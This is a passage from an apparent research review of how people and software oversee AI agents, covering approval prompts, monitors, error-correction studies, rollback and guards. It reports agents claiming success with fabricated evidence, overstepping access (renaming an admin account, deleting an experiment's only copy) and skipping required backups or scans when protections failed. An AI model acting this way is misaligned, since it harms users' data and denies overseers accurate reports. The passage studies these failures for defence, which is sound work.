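The designs cannot be ranked by their catch rates, because the errors differed in difficulty and participants had very different reasons to expect them. In the code study, the repair rate for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75% under the same procedure.

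The best-supported finding is that people who approve routine-looking commands one at a time let most of the dangerous ones through. Flaws in Anthropic's experiment leave the exact rate uncertain, but they would have to be enormous to hide a reliable safeguard. Among possible improvements, checks at intervals have the strongest evidence of a benefit. They saved time in an experiment where every participant tried both schedules, and the saving was much larger than chance would explain, but the experiment did not measure harm. Prompts that show the user's restriction and the relevant history have the best evidence for catching harmful actions before they happen. Reviews of finished work have less support as a safeguard. They missed about half of the errors or more, came too late to stop effects that had already occurred, and often left people confident in a wrong result.

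This suggests that the refund shop should use few prompts and include more information in each one. A prompt for the €180 payment could show the amount alongside the customer's message, the price of the lamp and the sentence from the returns policy.

None of these experiments compared approving single actions, checking at intervals and reviewing finished work on the same errors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has a partly similar design. All participants follow the same 18 actions of a simulated assistant, and they either approve each one, answer only when the assistant is unsure, or write standing rules beforehand. But 18 actions in about 15 minutes are too few to show what happens after 50 prompts.

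The experiments also did not test trained operators on their own systems, although a company could do this safely with Anthropic's method of changing only the text of a prompt. Such a test could run for weeks, with harmful requests as rare as they are in ordinary work. It could also compare operators who see every prompt with operators who see only prompts flagged by a guard, as they would in many harnesses.

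None of the experiments varied how many agents one person supervises. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants ran three tasks at once and missed several errors, but nobody did the same tasks one at a time for comparison.

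## Recorded runs: where errors begin and how often agents correct them

The experiments with reviewers mostly used errors that the researchers had planted or already knew about. Recorded runs show where errors arise naturally and whether the agent corrects them before someone else has to.

### How researchers read a run

Researchers read a finished run from start to end and mark the step where an error began, the step where an agent or tool first detected it, and the step where the agent corrected it, if it did. In the refund run, the error begins at call 21, when the model misreads the returns policy. Researchers leave the other two marks blank because the agent neither detects nor corrects the misreading.

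Some studies mark every error in a run, including those that turn out to be harmless, while others start from a failure and look for the error that led to it. People reviewing a run they know failed may blame an early choice that would have looked reasonable at the time.

### A study of 95 failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) at Villanova University examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, mostly to answer questions using websites, files and code. In each run, they looked for the earliest error whose effects carried through to the final failure.

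These errors began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger of the two collections. In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision even though it had enough information. In another 26%, it invented something, such as a fact it had never looked up.

| Finding | Runs |
|---|---|
| All failed runs | 95 |
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 (72%) |
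| An agent had this evidence but did not act on it | 60 (88% of the 68) |
| An agent or tool flagged a deviation | 29 (31%) |
| A response removed the error completely | 0 |
| Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough | 35 |

In 41 of the 60 runs with unused evidence, no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but did not use it. For example, one agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

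Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. When they made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the problem came back in another form.

Restoring an earlier state would not have helped in 56 runs, because the error lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. Restoring would have been enough in 35 runs, but only if something had first detected the error.

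### The agent that renamed its own account

Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate how such errors develop with a run from a separate collection, set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server.

The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching for Alex. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended with no repository copied and the account still under the wrong name.

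Evidence against the agent's belief appeared twice in the record, but the agent never checked who had received the message. A monitor that looked only for error messages would have found nothing wrong, because the renaming and the message had both gone through. A permission rule against changing user accounts would have stopped the first mistake. Restoring the agent's own state after the run would not have changed the account name back, because the name was stored in the company's chat system.

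### How often agents correct themselves

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied successful runs as well as failed ones. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs with 1,403 errors. The agents corrected 725 of these errors (52%) themselves. They corrected 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks from OSWorld and 32.8% on tasks done entirely on websites.

An error counted as corrected once the record showed that the agent had removed the obstacle, whether or not it finished the task. In one run, an agent searching for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, and then typed the airport code into the address bar. It noticed the mistake at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8.

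The median correction took two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Agents that visibly noticed an error usually did so within about a step. The time they then needed to correct it varied much more.

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors per run | Errors corrected | Uncorrected errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
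| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 273 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected the largest share of its errors, but Kimi K2.5 made fewer errors and left slightly fewer uncorrected, so the share corrected is not enough on its own to compare agents. GPT-5's lower share may be partly due to the recordings, which had no screenshots to confirm corrections.

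Agents completed 60% of tasks when they corrected every error, 18% when they corrected only some and 21% when they corrected none. One uncorrected error can be enough to make a task fail. If an agent has a 55% chance of correcting each error, independently of the others, it will correct all the errors in about one in six runs with three errors.

After correcting one error, agents corrected 76% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. However, a type of error that an agent has already corrected once is probably easy for it to correct, which could produce the same pattern without any learning.

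### Why the two studies differ

In the Villanova study, Wang, Wen and colleagues found no complete corrections in 95 runs, while Duan and colleagues found 725 in 1,259. Most of this difference comes from how the researchers selected runs and errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues chose failed runs and looked for the error that had led to each failure. An error that the agent had fully corrected could hardly have led to a failure, so the method almost entirely explains the count of zero.

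The agents in the failed runs corrected some errors. In 11 runs, the Villanova annotations placed the error later than previous human annotators had. In most of these, the humans had marked a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure. The study therefore describes uncorrected errors but does not measure how often agents correct themselves.

In about 16 of the 95 runs, a content filter at the model provider stopped the coordinating agent, so it lost the chance to correct errors. The harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

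*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, covering 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs of coding agents on the same 89 terminal tasks. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Signs of an error appeared about equally often in failed runs (72%) and successful ones (74%). But agents responded to at least one sign while recovery was still possible in only 37% of the failed runs, compared with 92% of the successful ones.

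An agent's failure to act on evidence of an error therefore predicts a failed run better than the presence of that evidence alone. This does not prove that making agents respond to the evidence would save most failed runs, because the signs may be harder to interpret on difficult tasks.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used a stricter definition of recovery: the agent had to solve the whole task after its first mistake. Agents did so in 30.5% of runs overall, 72% in software repair and 19% in terminal work. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, since a failing test can expose an error that the agent overlooked. They treat these recovery figures as preliminary. The refund agent gets little feedback of this kind, because the payment provider confirms a €180 refund in the same way as one for €45.

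### Whether to intervene or wait

If agents correct about half of their errors, a monitor that interrupts at every error will often do so unnecessarily, while one that always waits will leave the other half uncorrected. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it.

ReCoF receives the task and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots. Several classifiers, trained on earlier errors with known outcomes, estimate the chance that the agent will fail to correct the current error. A separate language model reads the same steps and makes a yes-or-no prediction. ReCoF weights each classifier's estimate according to that prediction, combines the estimates, and adjusts for the model that runs the agent. If the result exceeds a threshold, ReCoF recommends intervention.

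Duan and colleagues report an average relative improvement in Macro-F1 of 9.02% over the strongest alternative. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising corrected and uncorrected errors. The absolute gains were 4.8 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3 for Kimi K2.5, bringing all three scores to 73–74%. Most of the average gain came from Kimi K2.5, but judging from the results, its test set contained only 55 errors.

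The agents left 94 of the 238 errors in the whole test set uncorrected. The reported rates imply that ReCoF would have recommended help for about 65 of these and missed about 29. It would also have interrupted the agents at about 30 of the 144 errors they went on to correct. ReCoF would therefore have been right for about 75% of the errors, compared with 61% for always waiting.

The value of such a prediction depends on how much time an uncorrected error would waste. Suppose an intervention takes two minutes and always works. Without a prediction, intervening saves time on average if an uncorrected error would waste more than about five minutes. That threshold falls to about three minutes if ReCoF recommends help and rises to about ten if it recommends waiting. So the prediction would not change the decision for an error that would waste one minute or one hour.

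Duan and colleagues also tell ReCoF at which step the error occurred, which a real monitor would not know. If a detector found only half of all errors, it and ReCoF together would direct help to about 35% of those that the agent would leave uncorrected. The researchers did not carry out any interventions, so the results do not show how many tasks ReCoF would save. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which interventions by an accurate critic lowered task success because they disrupted runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

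Their own study shows that predictors of whole-run failure can score well without using any information from the current run. The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Suppose an agent succeeds at one task in nine of ten attempts and at another in only one of ten. A predictor that scores every attempt by its task's failure rate achieves an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, but only 0.5 within either task, because it gives every attempt at that task the same score.

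When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task by the same agent, monitors scored only 0.50–0.55 early in the run. Stopping runs early was worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84–0.93. These figures do not apply directly to ReCoF, which predicts what happens to a single error. Duan and colleagues tested ReCoF on tasks that were not in its training data, but it could still score well partly by identifying hard tasks.

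Waiting for an agent to correct itself is also safe only if the error does no serious harm in the meantime. The median correction on desktop tasks takes two steps, and the refund agent sends the €180 two calls after misreading the policy. At that speed, it would correct its mistake just as the money left. A payment therefore needs a check beforehand, even if the agent will probably notice its own error.

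### How far the results can be trusted

Claude, a language model, annotated the Villanova runs, with one instance per run. Wang, Wen and colleagues report no human check of these annotations. Claude's annotation was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs that had both, although Claude and the human labelers were answering slightly different questions.

Rahman and colleagues found reason to be cautious about such annotations when they asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long coding runs. Even the best found the exact step in only 27% of failed software repair runs and 32% of failed terminal runs, although the best came within three steps about half the time. Two human annotators agreed substantially, though not always, on where the first mistake was.

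The evidence that errors begin early includes labels checked by people as well as Claude's annotations. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, people checked and finalised every label. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the runs had a median length of 27 steps. Duan and colleagues also had three researchers check every annotation produced by two language models, though seeing the models' labels may have influenced the researchers.

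Newer models have since replaced all those tested in ReInBench and in Zhao and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and corrected a larger share, so current agents may do better on the same tasks, but they may also work on longer and harder ones. In *CUA-Recovery* (2026), six agents took over long desktop runs that already contained an error. They recognised at most 44% of these errors and completed at most 25.5% of tasks within three attempts, which suggests that handing a faulty run to another agent is not a reliable fix.

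Most mistakes in the recorded tasks also had little consequence. None of the 95 Villanova failures affected anything outside the test system, and a wrong click in a practice spreadsheet does no harm. Correction rates from such tasks are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would correct mistakes that affect the outside world.

Even a successful run can do permanent damage. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection, three-quarters of them irreversible. In one run, where the benchmark scored the task as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which contained the only copy of a long-running experiment.

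### What this means for the timing of checks

An early error may go unnoticed for a long time. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a coding agent tried at step 2 to move into a project directory. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the directory was not a repository. Checking the current directory at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

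When a sign appeared, it came at a median of about step 16, often too late for the agent to recover. The median window between the decisive error and the point after which no agent recovered was one step, although 44% of failed runs left at least three steps.

A review at the end of a run comes too late to prevent the wasted work, and the agent's account may mislead the reviewer. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence. These results favour checking evidence during the run, especially before the agent acts on a new conclusion.

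However, a monitor that only reads the run as it unfolds catches few failures in time. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read partial runs and judge whether recovery was still possible. It recognised 18% of the runs that were already beyond recovery when it knew only the task's name, and 29% when it also had the requirements. At best, it flagged about 9% of failures before recovery became impossible. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that independent judges reading the evidence agents ignored could have reached 74% of the errors in their sample. But this estimate comes from annotations made in hindsight, and nobody reran the tasks with a judge in place.

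The refund shop could add a narrower check between calls 21 and 22 that compares the proposed refund with the returns policy before the agent records its decision. If the two conflicted, the harness would also have to correct the misreading in the model's input.

The shop would still need a final review, because in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single decisive mistake for an earlier check to catch.

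## Experiments on undoing and repairing agents' actions

Agents left about half of their errors uncorrected in the recorded runs that Duan and colleagues studied. Someone then has to undo the effects of those errors or make up for them. Recent experiments suggest that rollback can help agents finish many more tasks. Nearly all of these experiments restored files or simulated records, so they provide much less evidence on payments and emails.

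### Six ways to recover

Suppose a travel agency's AI agent books a hotel room for 12 July when the customer asked for 12 June. The agent writes the booking into the agency's database, charges the customer's card €300 through a payment provider, and emails a confirmation.

A retry sends the same call again after it fails. This helps if a connection drops, but it doesn't correct the wrong date. If the payment provider's response never arrives, the harness cannot determine whether the charge went through, and a retry may charge another €300. Many payment systems therefore accept an identifier with each request. When the provider receives the same identifier twice, it returns the first result without charging again.

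An agent that replans keeps the current state and chooses different next steps. It could notice the mistake and book a room for June, but the July booking, charge and email remain unless the new plan deals with them too.

Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the booking removes the record from the agency's database but doesn't undo the charge or the email, which have already taken effect outside the system.

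Compensation can offset them. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga pattern, an orderly way to do this for long database transactions. The designer splits the work into steps and pairs each one with a compensating step. If something fails, the system runs the compensating steps for everything it has completed, in reverse order. Here it would email a correction, refund the charge and cancel the booking record. The result may still differ from the original state. The hotel may keep a €40 cancellation fee, which someone has to pay, and the customer may already have bought a flight for July because of the first email.

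With staging, the harness holds changes back until they pass a check. The agency could queue the booking, the charge and the email, and discard all three if the dates don't match the request. The agency then has nothing to undo, but the hotel may sell the room to someone else while the booking waits.

A person who takes over from the agent can do things that the agent has no tool for, such as phoning the hotel and persuading it to waive its fee. The handover itself does not restore anything. The person needs an accurate list of what has already happened, or they may charge the customer again.

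| Mechanism | Booking record | €300 charge | Confirmation email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Still wrong | Remains, perhaps twice | Remains, perhaps twice |
| Replan | Wrong until the agent changes it | Remains unless the plan includes a refund | Remains |
| Rollback | Restored | Remains | Remains |
| Compensation | Cancelled | Refunded, less any fee | Corrected by a second email |
| Staging, if the check finds the error | Never entered | Never made | Never sent |
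| Handover | A person can correct it | A person can negotiate a refund | A person can explain it |

### Why agents make recovery harder

Duplicate detection works best when a program repeats exactly the same request, but a language model writes each retry afresh. If the harness derives the identifier from the request's text, and the model describes the payment as "one room, Hotel Lisboa" the first time and "Hotel Lisboa, 1 room" the second, the identifiers differ and the provider charges the card twice. The same can happen if the model makes up the identifier itself. A safer harness assigns one identifier to the payment for a given booking and reuses it however the model words the call. This still fails if the agent opens a second booking before it retries.

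Stored state can also be intact yet wrong. A database can detect a half-finished write, but it can't detect that a booking was made for 12 July by mistake, because the record is complete and valid. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, examined 1,350 runs in which agents filled in grids, such as weekly plans, with values they had looked up. The agents declared 1,074 of these runs finished. In 393 of those (37%), the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had correctly confirmed as saved. A backup taken at the end of such a run would preserve the mistake.

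Rollback causes another problem if the agent has already released effects. If the harness restores both the database and the model's input to the moment before the booking, the input no longer includes the €300 charge, so the agent charges the card again when it books the room for June. To prevent this, the harness could keep a log of released effects outside the checkpoints and add it to the input after every rollback.

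### Restoring files and the model's input together

Until recently, there was little evidence on how well agents recover with any of these methods. In their June 2026 survey, *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues classified 435 works on agents that keep state from one task to the next. They found a rollback mechanism in only 27, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it used. They call their counts scoping estimates rather than a census, but they searched specifically for work on rollback several times, which makes it less likely that they missed a large literature.

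Later papers have begun to supply these measurements. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a checkpoint of the model's input and the agent's workspace files each time the model decides what to do next. When the agent judges that it cannot make further progress, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The harness restores the files and the input, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

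The harness takes the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of carrying them out again, so it would not repeat a payment made in those steps. The agent could still repeat a payment made after the checkpoint, because it works through that part of the run again. Zhuang and colleagues state that their system cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services.

They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. After each submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had failed. A run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed the same one five times in a row.

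| GPT-5.4 on the 82 tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewinding with files, input and note | 87.8% |
| Rewinding without restoring the model's input | 65.9% |
| Rewinding without the note | 51.2% |
| Rewinding without restoring the files | 43.9% |

When the harness restored the model's input but not the files, the agent completed fewer tasks than with no rewinding. Its input described the earlier workspace, while the folder still contained the later changes. Rewinding without restoring the input produced a small gain, but this may be due to chance, since in about a quarter of cases three runs of the same task in the same setting did not all end the same way.

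One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and build a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately damaged test images unchanged. It repaired the library correctly, but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six images with valid ones. An agent without rewinding tried to recreate the damaged images but could not reproduce their exact contents. Another started from scratch 26 times, each time restoring the images but losing the repairs. The agent with AgentRewind returned to just before it built the catalogue, kept the repairs and met all ten requirements.

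Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had got stuck without rewinding and continued two identical copies of each, one with rewinding available and one without. Agents completed 15 of the 50 tasks when they could rewind and 4 when they could not, so most runs failed even with rewinding.

The gain of 26 percentage points is probably larger than most users would see. Many of the 82 tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse, such as rewriting a project's version history, which gives rollback an unusual advantage. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues also set no limit on time, steps or tokens, so agents that rewound could keep working for longer. They also told the agent after each submission that something was wrong, and an agent without that feedback might never decide to rewind.

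### What the agent should remember after rollback

The note mattered because an agent that remembers nothing after a rollback may repeat its mistake, but if it remembers everything, it may believe things that are no longer true. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the memories that help an agent avoid repeating a mistake from those that rollback has made false.

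In their system, a reviewing model examines the run at intervals and whenever the agent asks for help. If it decides to roll back, a selector identifies the stretch of the run that probably caused the failure. It then picks the latest checkpoint from which the agent can avoid the obstacle, which preserves as much finished work as possible. The agent keeps its goal, general facts about the environment, a history of what it achieved in earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure, but discards the abandoned attempt's claims about the current state. In the booking example, the agent would remember that the hotel's website puts the month before the day, but not that it has booked a room.

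The main comparison of the two parts used DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments:

| What the system did | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Extra model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept lessons, without rollback | 70.48% | 36.5 | 8.12 |
| Rolled back, without keeping lessons | 69.37% | 46.7 | 11.82 |
| Both | 76.75% | 42.4 | 9.85 |

An agent without rollback or lessons completed 67.89% of the tasks, so each added little alone. Together they added nearly nine percentage points, and the agent needed fewer steps than with rollback alone because it repeated less of its failed work. Every method had the same interaction budget, which makes this comparison fairer in this respect than the AgentRewind test.

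The result depends heavily on when the reviewer steps in. When reviews came at fixed rather than adaptive intervals, the full system completed only 69.00% of tasks, despite more reviews and rollbacks. An older rollback method averaged about three rollbacks per task and completed 53.51%, well below the ordinary agent. Frequent rollback can evidently waste work that was going well.

The rule about forgetting the abandoned attempt also needs an exception for released effects, which rollback does not undo. For example, the statement "I have charged the customer €300" comes from the abandoned attempt and sounds like a claim about the old state, but it is still true after rollback. Yu and colleagues tested their rule in settings where restoring a checkpoint reset the whole simulated world. For GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, they restored the agent's workspace files.

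Pakhomov and colleagues tested directly what happens when the model's input disagrees with the world. They froze 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, and let another model continue from exactly the same state with different versions of the history. They measured the share of selected remaining entries that the new model got right, including the wrong one in most cases:

| History that the new model received | Entries correct at the end |
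|---|---|
| Original history | 50% |
| History rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |
| Original history plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original history plus a note naming the error and the correct value | 66% |

Both the rewritten history and the useful note contained the correct value. The note may have helped because it also showed that the grid was still wrong, whereas the rewritten history made the repair look finished. Attribution could also matter, since the note came in the user's name and the false entry in the rewritten history appeared as the agent's own action. About 80% of the continuations with the rewritten history used all 24 steps, compared with 60% of those with the useful note, so the step limit may account for part of the gap.

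In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after a write to the database of a simulated app. They then varied whether the database contained the change and whether the tool's message reported success. The success rates below combine GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| | Message reported failure | Message reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Database did not contain the change | 45% | 28% |
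| Database contained the change | 38% | 49% |

In both database states, the models did better when the message matched the database, and this pattern was clear in six of the eight models tested. The worst combination occurs when a harness removes a booking from the database but leaves "booking saved" in the model's input. The opposite mismatch is also dangerous, because an agent told that a completed payment failed has good reason to pay again.

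Pakhomov and colleagues chose these mismatches, so the experiments do not show how often such mismatches arise in ordinary use. But the results give a practical reason to keep errors in the history until someone has repaired their effects. Software that shortens long histories to save space could easily remove the record of these errors.

### Finding a way back before acting

A harness can also look for a way to undo an action before it allows the action. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, present a guard that does this. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down how to reverse it and gives the entry a confidence weight w between 0 and 1. The guard then searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, and scores each step:

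| Type of reversal | Score | Possible example in the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | w | Delete the booking record |
| Inverse under a condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Cancel free of charge before the deadline |
| Compensation with a loss | w × (1 − loss) | Refund the charge less a fee |
| None, because the action uses something up | 0 | Redeem a single-use voucher |
| None, because the effect leaves the system | 0 | Send the confirmation email |

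A sequence's score is the lowest score within it, and the guard blocks anything below 0.80. If the author is fully confident that a charge is refundable (w = 1) but assigns cancellation fees a loss of 0.25, the charge scores 0.75 and the guard blocks it. Under these rules, the guard would also block every confirmation email, including correct ones.

Kang and colleagues tested the guard in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six models. The guard raised the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tasks, the reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models but fell for the two that had done best without a guard. In the shop tasks, it fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24.

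This pattern would make sense if the guard mostly stopped weaker models from making bad bookings and stronger models from making good ones. However, Kang and colleagues did not measure prevented harm, and they note that their results cannot separate the benefit of the search from that of blocking more actions. With one small model on the airline tasks, a simpler method based on a register of compensating actions scored 0.44, compared with 0.46 for POLAR and 0.35 without protection, so the search may have added little in that case.

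The guard also never carries out the sequence it finds. Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis that people can inspect, not as proof that recovery will work. For instance, the hotel might have changed its refund rules since someone wrote the entry.

### Letting the agent inspect changes and undo them

Files allow a more permissive approach, because software can keep the originals while an agent makes changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that stages every change the agent makes. The agent sees the files as changed, but the real ones stay the same until the user commits the changes, which the agent cannot do.

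After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can restore them if the rollback was a mistake.

In one experiment, Claude Code worked on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, the damage went ahead in ten tasks, and in the other one the agent became suspicious and asked the user first. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three it accepted the changes, but the real files were intact because nobody had committed the changes.

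Those three cases show the limits of letting an agent judge the effects of its own commands. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent saw the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. In the other two, it accepted overwritten settings because they fitted the purpose of the command. The user would have to catch such changes in the final review, and the researchers did not test whether people would. In the reviewer experiments described earlier, people missed about half or more of the errors in finished work. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so their lists of changes were short.

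YoloFS did not make ordinary work noticeably harder. In 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and the average number of permission prompts fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Changes inside the project needed no prompt because the user could reject them afterwards. The user cannot undo an agent's reading of a password file, so YoloFS asks before the agent reads sensitive locations, which by default include the user's home directory.

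CAPER, described earlier, uses a separate model to approve or reject the observed effects of each command, whereas YoloFS leaves that decision first to the agent and then, at the end, to the user.

### When the protection service fails

If a backup service is down and an agent edits a file anyway, there is no copy to restore. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when such protections fail. Its tasks required a backup before a file change, a scan for sensitive data before an upload, or a check of access rights before a database query. The researchers made services fail and recorded whether the agent went ahead without protection.

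Seven models attempted 12 types of task. Agents dropped the protection after a fault in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) when the faults targeted the protection service, and in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%) when the faults were random. The rate was lower with random faults partly because fewer of those agents encountered one. In 39 of the 50 runs where agents dropped the protection, they still completed the task, so checking only the result would not have revealed the problem.

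Even when every service worked, agents acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs (33.5%), so faults were not the main cause of missing protection. The models differed widely, which the average doesn't show. GPT-4.1 mini skipped the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults, while DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36.

Clearer error messages helped little. In a further test with four models, agents dropped protection in 43 of 143 runs with an explicit message that the service had failed, and in 48 of 142 with a message that its status was unknown. Agents sometimes planned to continue even after a verification tool had confirmed that the protection was missing. Some models dropped protection more often when failures could repeat. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 7 of 36 runs when only one failure could occur, and in 20 of 36 when up to three could.

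Ma and colleagues therefore built ARGUS, a gate that the agent cannot skip. It attaches each requirement to an action's effect rather than to a particular tool. If the backup service is down, for example, the agent may copy the original file by other means, but must do so before changing it. The gate checks the copy itself rather than a record of a call to the backup tool. It repeats its checks just before each action takes effect, because a file may have changed since the last scan.

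Ma and colleagues compared this gate with and without guidance on safe alternatives, which were available to every agent. In the runs with faults, the first three calls to the protection service failed. Across healthy and faulty conditions, agents without the gate acted unprotected in 97 runs, while no agent with the gate did so in 576 planned runs. They note that a gate that checks every action correctly should allow no unprotected actions in such a test. The result does not show that a real deployment would route every action through the gate.

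When the gate only blocked unprotected actions, agents left much of the work unfinished, as usually happens with systems that fail closed. Agents using GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 runs with blocking alone, and safely completed 21 of 33 when guidance was added. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. GPT-4o mini improved more, but the confidence interval for its improvement reaches zero, so the evidence is stronger for DeepSeek Flash. The other two models gained little, one of them because it already completed nearly every run with blocking alone.

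ARGUS also lets an agent test a whole recovery plan on a copy of the system before carrying it out, but agents carried out only 21 such plans. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from simpler help, such as messages telling the agent which requirement was still unmet and how to meet it. An operator could add such messages to an existing guard with much less work than the full system requires.

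### Which effects the experiments could reach

The experiments differ in what they restored or held back, and the results for files do not carry over to payments.

| Source | What the system or researchers controlled | Released effects |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Restored workspace files and the model's input | Out of reach |
| Yu and colleagues | Restored simulated worlds, workspace files and the model's input | Not tested |
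| Pakhomov and colleagues | Changed histories and test databases | Simulated apps only |
| Kang and colleagues | Blocked calls in simulated customer service | Simulated bookings and payments, with no recovery carried out |
| *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* | Staged and restored files | Asked before reads of sensitive files |
| Ma and colleagues | Blocked unprotected file changes, uploads and queries | Prevented unsafe uploads in a test environment |

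The strongest results concern state in a sandbox. The work on released effects tested prevention in simulations. None of these six studies measured how much of a real loss an agent or a person could recover afterwards, or compared automatic recovery with handing the run to a person.

Researchers could safely test part of this question in a payment provider's test mode. They could interrupt the booking agent after the charge but before the confirmation, restore it from a checkpoint, and count how often it charges the card twice. They could then vary whether the harness keeps a log of actions that have already taken effect outside the agent, and whether it reuses the same payment identifier after the restore. To test compensation, they could record the fees that remain after each refund and how long the customer waits for the money.

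None of the finance, law and security benchmarks that Ding and colleagues covered scored whether an agent could reverse a trade, a legal filing or a grant of access after its authorisation had lapsed. Ma and colleagues tested a way to prevent actions whose authorisation is no longer valid, using scripted cases in four areas, including payments. When their gate checked the current authorisation just before acting, it rejected all 112 operations that relied on an outdated one. The same check would stop a payment that a manager had approved and then cancelled, provided that the cancellation arrived before the money left.

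## Usage data from deployed agents

Agent suppliers can see from usage records how people supervise agents in ordinary work, when the users' own files and deadlines are at stake. These records cover far more people than any experiment. But nobody has labelled most of the recorded actions as acceptable or unacceptable, so the records are a much better measure of how often people approve actions than of how often they are right to do so.

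### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

An approval rate cannot show this by itself, because most requests may be safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose three users each answer 1,000 prompts and reject 30 of them:

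| User | Unacceptable actions requested | Unacceptable actions rejected | Acceptable actions rejected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Rarely reads prompts | 30 | 4 | 26 | 87% |
| Reads every prompt, often wants another approach | 2 | 2 | 28 | 0% |

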